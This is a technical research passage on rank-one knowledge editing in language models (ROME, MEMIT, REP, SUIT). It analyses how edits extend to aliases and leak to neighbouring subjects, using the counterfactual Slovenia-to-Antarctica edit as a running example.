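In a rival explanation, the key matters less. *One Mask to Rule Them All* reports that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on a shared subset of the edited weights, whichever fact they change. A trained mask identifies this subset and restores the original answers. It reversed 80% of the edits used to train it and over 70% of unseen edits by removing what the researchers call overattention in later layers. Applying the mask during editing reduced edit success from 98% to 38%.

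They conclude that an edit suppresses the old fact without overwriting it. The held-out edits are good evidence for this. A mask trained on other facts contains no information about where Slovenia is, so if it brings back "Europe", the model must have kept that answer somewhere. They also claim that overattention keeps edits in place. The evidence for this is strong but incomplete, because more than a third of edits still succeeded with the mask in place, as did almost 30% of the held-out edits.

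Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. They split the probability of each answer into contributions from individual layers and compared the model before and after editing. In successful edits, attention in the middle and later layers contributed most to raising the new object's probability, while attention and MLPs together lowered the old object's. This analysis is only observational, so on its own it can't show that these contributions cause the edit to succeed.

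Suppression fits the mathematics of the update reasonably well. ROME completely replaces the layer's output for the edited key, but it changes only one matrix, so other layers can still supply "Europe". A key with a lower retrieved fraction also keeps part of the old output. A large inserted value could then attract extra attention at the end of the prompt and suppress the old answer. That would explain why different edits share a mechanism even though their subjects have nearly perpendicular keys, but nobody has shown that the value's size causes the overattention.

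If this account is right, a reworded prompt can bring back the old answer without changing the key, just by reducing attention to "ia". Keys would still matter, because a token that retrieves little of the value would attract less attention. But improving the key would fix only some of the failures.

Prompts that differ only after the name have identical keys, so they can be used to test this. One could collect wordings on which the Slovenia edit succeeds and wordings on which it fails, then measure how strongly the end of each prompt attends to "ia" in the later layers. If this attention is weaker in the failing prompts, and artificially raising it brings back "Antarctica", then the loss of attention caused the failure. If raising it makes no difference, the inserted vector probably doesn't suit the new wording.

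## Repairing missed aliases and contexts

The simplest repair for an edit that misses "Republic of Slovenia" is to include that name when computing the key. ROME already averages over prefixes and could average over several names in the same way, reading each key at the last token of that name. (CoRE's improved prefixes vary only the text before the name.)

### Averaging over aliases

Suppose an edit averages the keys of $n$ names, and enough prefixes have removed the noise. Suppose also that each name's key has a whitened squared length $L$ and that every pair of names has a whitened similarity $c$. The averaged key then has the same similarity to every name:

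$$k_*^T C^{-1} k_i = \frac{L + (n-1)\,c}{n}$$

As $n$ grows, this similarity falls from $L$ towards $c$, so a mean of distant keys only partly matches each of them. In ROME, every name in the average still has a retrieved fraction of exactly 1, because that fraction is the similarity divided by $k_*^T C^{-1} k_*$, which has the same value. But the smaller divisor makes the change written into the matrix larger, so unrelated keys retrieve more of it too.

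MEMIT doesn't make up for it, because its edited key retrieves only $s/(1+s)$ of the change, where $s$ is the key's squared length measured with $C_0$, and averaging distant keys makes $s$ smaller. The table uses the earlier made-up values, $L = 6$ and $c = 1.8$, and sets MEMIT's constant so that a single name retrieves two thirds of the change. Leakage is the mean squared fraction of the change that ordinary keys retrieve, relative to an edit with one name.

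| Names averaged | Each name, ROME | A name left out, ROME | Leakage, ROME | Each name, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.46 | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.68 | 2.3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 2.7 | 0.43 |

If "Antarctica" requires a fraction of 0.4, a ROME edit that averages the keys of two names also works for a third name left out of the average. This is because the made-up names' keys have a part in common, which averaging keeps while shrinking the parts specific to each name. If the keys had nothing in common, a name left out would retrieve nothing, however many names the average contained.

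Real names are less evenly spaced. If two of three names have a similarity of 5 to each other and 0 to the third, the mean of their keys gives the close pair a fraction of 1.18 each and the third only 0.64. The number of texts for each name also matters. Adding "Republic of Slovenia" as a single text to ROME's usual 21 raises its fraction only from 0.30 to 0.35, so each alias needs about as many texts as the original name.

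Changing the edited layer takes even less work. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), the cosine similarity between a subject's keys in original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25, and generalization fell with it. This is a reason to edit a lower layer for reworded prompts that keep the subject's name, though aliases with different spellings may need a higher one.

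### One key for each alias

MEMIT can also treat each name as a separate entry in a batch, with its own key and the same required change. Let $t$ be the similarity between two names, measured with $C_0$ like $s$. Under the same assumptions, each name retrieves

$$\frac{s + (n-1)\,t}{1 + s + (n-1)\,t}$$

With $s = 2$ and $t = 0.6$, this is 0.72 for two names and 0.88 for ten, compared with 0.57 and 0.43 for an averaged key. Each entry adds to what the other names retrieve, so more names now help. But they also increase leakage, which is nearly five times as high with ten names as with one.

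The formula assumes that all the names need the same change. MEMIT normally searches for each entry's change separately, so the results could differ between "Slovenia" and "Republic of Slovenia". When similar keys need different changes, the entries interfere, a problem EAMET tries to reduce. It would be safer to search once, over prompts with all the names, and use the result for every entry.

Scialanga and colleagues tried a similar idea with poor results. Their method, CompMEMIT, edits a model with the original prompt and ten prompts whose answers follow from the new fact. For example, an edit that changes the US president might include a prompt about the president's son. They restored the model after each edit, so damage from earlier edits can't explain the results. CompMEMIT's alias score was 10.1% in GPT-2 XL and 8.5% in Llama-2-7B, compared with 52.0% and 47.7% for plain ROME. It also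 did worse than ROME on questions that combine the new fact with another one, even though the added prompts were of this kind.

Scialanga and colleagues write that CompMEMIT was worse than ROME in every respect, but their figures contain one exception. In Llama-2-7B, 48.8% of other facts about the same subject stayed correct after CompMEMIT edits, compared with 29.9% after ROME edits. This may only be because the CompMEMIT edits were weak.

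The result is a reason for caution with large batches of related prompts, but it is weak evidence about aliases. The implied prompts have different answers, so MEMIT has to store different changes under keys that are probably similar, whereas aliases all need the same answer. Nobody seems to have published a test of a MEMIT batch made up only of aliases.

The closest tested case uses translations. In *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) edited 700 facts in 12 languages and compared ways of combining the languages. Each score is the average of efficacy, generalization, specificity and accuracy on questions one reasoning step away from the edit.

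| How MEMIT handled the languages | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One language at a time | 63.9 | 67.1 |
| All languages in one batch | 59.6 | 61.0 |
| Separate updates, averaged | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Separate updates, added | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The made-up model reproduces this order. With twelve names, adding separately computed updates gives each name 2.9 times the intended change, because each name also retrieves part of the other eleven updates. Averaging the updates gives 0.24 times the intended change, and computing them in one batch gives 0.90. Lee and colleagues also found that scaling the combined update up slightly usually helped, as expected if MEMIT gives every key slightly less than the intended change.

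Putting all the languages in one batch lowers scores by 4 to 6 points. Some of this drop may come from the size of the batch, 8,400 entries instead of 700. The prompts also differ in more than the subject's name, and each language has its own form of the answer. A batch of English aliases should be easier in both respects.

### Learning to move keys towards the edited one

Listing aliases helps most with the names on the list. The Robust Edit Pathway (REP), which Yan and colleagues propose, tries to go further by training a small adapter for each edit. The adapter sits just before the edited matrix and changes the keys that reach it:

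$$\hat k = g(k)\,p(k) + k$$

The projection $p(k)$ is a correction that should move an alias's key towards the edited key $k_*$. The gate $g(k)$ is a single number for each token. In use, the adapter applies the correction only if this number passes a threshold, which Yan and colleagues set at 0.9.

Two losses train the adapter. The first pulls the keys $k_s$ of other names for the subject towards the edited key, and the second keeps the edited key itself in place:

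$$L = -\left|\frac{\hat k_s^T}{\lVert \hat k_s\rVert}\,C^{-1}k_*\right| + \alpha\,\lVert \hat k_* - k_*\rVert^2$$

The paper averages the second term over coordinates, which only rescales $\alpha$. The first term divides by the length of $\hat k_s$ because the adapter otherwise learned to raise the similarity by making keys longer. The absolute value may be a weakness, because a strongly negative similarity gives the same loss as a strongly positive one but would push the answer away from "Antarctica".

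For each subject, Yan and colleagues used five of GPT-4o-mini's ten rephrasings for training and kept five for testing. They split ten random orderings of the name's tokens the same way. The "unseen" names in the table are therefore new, but the adapter was trained on other names for the same subject. Training takes only ten steps and doesn't use the new answer. Each cell gives the CounterFact score in percent, first without REP and then with it.

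| Model | Method | Rephrased, seen | Rephrased, unseen | Shuffled, unseen | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 61.0 → 88.0 | 62.6 → 75.5 | 13.7 → 28.7 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 73.3 → 89.9 | 73.4 → 84.4 | 32.0 → 45.2 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 71.1 → 95.5 | 71.8 → 84.8 | 14.3 → 41.6 | 94.1 → 92.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 84.0 → 93.1 | 82.4 → 89.2 | 28.6 → 62.7 | 89.2 → 85.5 |
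| Qwen2-7B | ROME | 63.2 → 81.0 | 62.7 → 75.6 | 18.1 → 65.4 | 95.6 → 91.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | MEMIT | 75.9 → 95.7 | 74.8 → 89.7 | 29.7 → 72.3 | 90.3 → 81.8 |

(The paper prints a gain of 31.5 points for MEMIT on unseen shuffled names in Llama-2-7B, but its own scores give 13.2.)

REP helps with new names. For ROME in Llama-2-7B, it removes about a third of the failures on unseen rephrasings but lowers specificity by 1.5 points. The gain on seen names is about twice as large, so much of what the adapter learns applies only to the names in its training data.

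Specificity drops much more in Qwen2-7B, by 8.5 points with MEMIT and from 92.5% to 76.4% with EMMET. The same model has the largest gains on unseen shuffled names. A gate that opens too easily would produce both changes. Neither training loss includes an unrelated subject, so neither directly trains the gate to stay closed for Croatia. Adding neighbours to the training data seems an obvious next step.

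REP also lowers efficacy on zsRE, for example from 97.2% to 93.1% with ROME in Mistral-7B. The adapter has to stay in the model after the edit, and Yan and colleagues tested it only with single edits. A newer editor, *ALOE* (2026), looks up edits by meaning, but after a long series of edits, the edited models gave the exact new answer to only 22% to 47% of rephrased prompts.

### Removing what all subjects have in common

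*SUIT* changes the key in the opposite direction, making it narrower. Part of any subject's key reflects general properties, such as being a proper noun, and an edit stored under that part affects other subjects too. To find the common part, the researchers computed keys for 10,000 subjects and used a singular value decomposition to list the directions in which these keys are largest. They kept the top directions until these accounted for a set share of the keys' total squared length, 40% in Llama 3 and 60% in GPT-J and Qwen2.5. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, the new key is

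$$k' = k - UU^T k$$

The method also restricts the value. It searches for two directions in the residual stream, one that makes the new answer more likely and one that makes the old answer less likely, and swaps the stream's components along them. It then computes the update with AlphaEdit's formula. AlphaEdit is a variant of MEMIT that writes only into directions along which ordinary keys have almost no component.

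Narrowing a key by removing its common part keeps the edit from reaching neighbouring subjects, but also weakens it for aliases. Suppose, ignoring whitening, that the common part has a squared length of 4 and the specific part has a squared length of 2. A neighbouring subject that matches only the common part retrieves $4/6$ of the edit, or 0.67. An alias that also matches half of the specific part retrieves $5/6$, or 0.83. Without the common part, the neighbour retrieves nothing and the alias drops to 0.5.

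Tests on Llama 3 show a similar trade-off. The tests used 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100 and required the model to generate the new answer.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 |
| AlphaEdit with the restricted key | 96.4 | 77.9 | 74.7 |
| AlphaEdit with the restricted value | 99.7 | 83.8 | 44.6 |
| Both restrictions (SUIT) | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 |

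The restricted key accounts for nearly all the gain in specificity but lowers generalization by 11 points. Adding the restricted value recovers that loss, which is surprising because the restricted value also lowers generalization when used alone. The paper says the two parts complement each other but doesn't explain how.

Another measurement supports the idea behind the restricted key. It is the ratio of the squared length of what the common part of a key retrieves from the update to the squared length of the whole output. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the ratio was 68% for MEMIT, 81% for AlphaEdit and 2% for SUIT. On paraphrases about the edited subject, it was 29% for MEMIT and 47% for AlphaEdit. Unwanted changes thus seem to depend on the common part more than wanted ones do.

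SUIT also works well when other text precedes the prompt, averaging 93.7% on the CHED contexts, compared with 91.0% for AlphaEdit. It shows no sign of improving results on aliases. In single edits to popular RippleEdits subjects, both methods scored 100% on aliases, but SUIT preserved fewer other facts about the edited subject (50.0% vs. 59.7%). After 5,000 CounterFact edits, SUIT's generalization score was 58.2%, below AlphaEdit's 69.4%. SUIT mainly protects other subjects, which could leave more room to widen the key by other means.

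### How far a key can widen

Every repair that extends an edit to more names also risks extending it to the wrong ones. In Llama-2-7B, the unrelated text whose key came closest to Michael Jordan's was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe". For East China Normal University, it was a passage about the location of a Chinese city. If a passage's key is closer to the edited key than an alias's key is, widening the range of keys that trigger the edit may affect the passage before it covers the alias.

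Yan and colleagues conclude that editing these subjects would inevitably change the model's output on the matching passages. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they report raw similarities rather than retrieved fractions and didn't test the edited model on the passages.

An editor can protect a known neighbour by adding its key to the batch with a required change of zero. Suppose all keys have a whitened squared length of 6 and Croatia's similarity to Slovenia is 3. A ROME edit to Slovenia then gives Croatia half of the change, and an alias whose similarity is 4 to Slovenia and 3 to Croatia gets 0.67 of it. Adding Croatia's key under EMMET's exact constraints lowers Croatia's fraction to 0 and the alias's only to 0.56. This protects only the neighbours that someone thinks to list, and few people editing a fact about Michael Jordan would list a passage about Kobe Bryant's assists.

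Other facts about the same subject are harder to protect, because their keys are almost identical to the edited fact's. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, asked MEMIT-edited models other questions about the edited subject. The models favoured the newly inserted answer over the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with 18% to 21% for questions about the same relation and a different subject. An edit that also reaches "Republic of Slovenia" may therefore make the model favour "Antarctica" when asked about the capital or language of the "Republic of Slovenia".

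The shared key also causes trouble when a batch edits several facts about one subject. Suppose that $n$ facts have the same key and need the changes $r_1, \ldots, r_n$. MEMIT's update then gives the same output change for all of them:

$$\Delta k = \frac{ns}{1+ns}\cdot\frac{r_1 + \cdots + r_n}{n}$$

Each fact gets at most $1/n$ of its own change, mixed with the changes meant for the others. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) reports that MEMIT's success rate falls to 46% with only five facts about one subject in a batch.

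Their remedy, MEMIT-Merge, searches for a single shared value. If $S$ is the set of relations and new objects for the subject $s$, it minimizes

$$\sum_{(r_j,\,o_j)\in S} -\log P_v[\,o_j \mid (s, r_j)\,]$$

Here $r_j$ is a relation, not a change. This raised success to 98% with five facts. In an earlier version of the paper, Dong and colleagues put 100 facts about one John Smith into a batch. Across four models, MEMIT-Merge succeeded on 51% to 71% of them and MEMIT on 27% to 38%. With 100 different subjects, both succeeded on at least 99%, so one vector can evidently hold only a limited number of answers.

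Making the edits one after another doesn't avoid the conflict. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found that the keys for two facts about one subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, and that later ROME, MEMIT and PMET edits damaged earlier ones. CounterFact rarely exposes this because it averages 1.1 facts per subject, compared with 4.9 in the benchmark built for the paper.

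An edit may sometimes reach an alias without widening the key. When Ye and colleagues questioned recent models in an ordinary chat format, the models often combined edited facts with other knowledge, even after edits with older methods. A model that reasons in writing might rewrite "Republic of Slovenia" as "Slovenia" before it answers. The last token of "Slovenia" would then produce a key close to the edited one.

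### Tests for a single edit

It makes sense to run the test prompts on the unedited model first and drop any it gets wrong. If a repair used a list of aliases, the test needs different ones. Each prompt should run on its own, and the model should write a full answer, because a short one can end before the model returns to "Europe" a sentence later.

| What to vary | Example | Correct result after the edit |
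|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" | Antarctica |
| Text before the prompt | The same prompt after a sentence about the weather, a long article, and a sentence about the European Union | Antarctica |
| Alias with the same ending | "Republic of Slovenia belongs to the continent of" | Antarctica |
| Alias with another ending | "The Slovene Republic belongs to the continent of" | Antarctica |
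| Spelling and tokens | "SLOVENIA", "Slovvenia", and the usual spelling after an opening quotation mark | Antarctica |
| Form of the question | "Which continent is Slovenia on?", with the chat template if the model uses one | Antarctica |
| Neighbouring subject | "Croatia belongs to the continent of" | Europe |
| Another fact about the subject | "Slovenia has its capital in" | Ljubljana |

Cao and colleagues include a test like the last one, in which giving Prince a new sibling must not change his mother. Repeating this test with each alias is useful because a repair that extends the new continent to "Republic of Slovenia" can also extend the edit's damage to other facts. When one of the "Antarctica" prompts fails, the retrieved fraction at the last token of the name helps show whether a better key could fix the failure.
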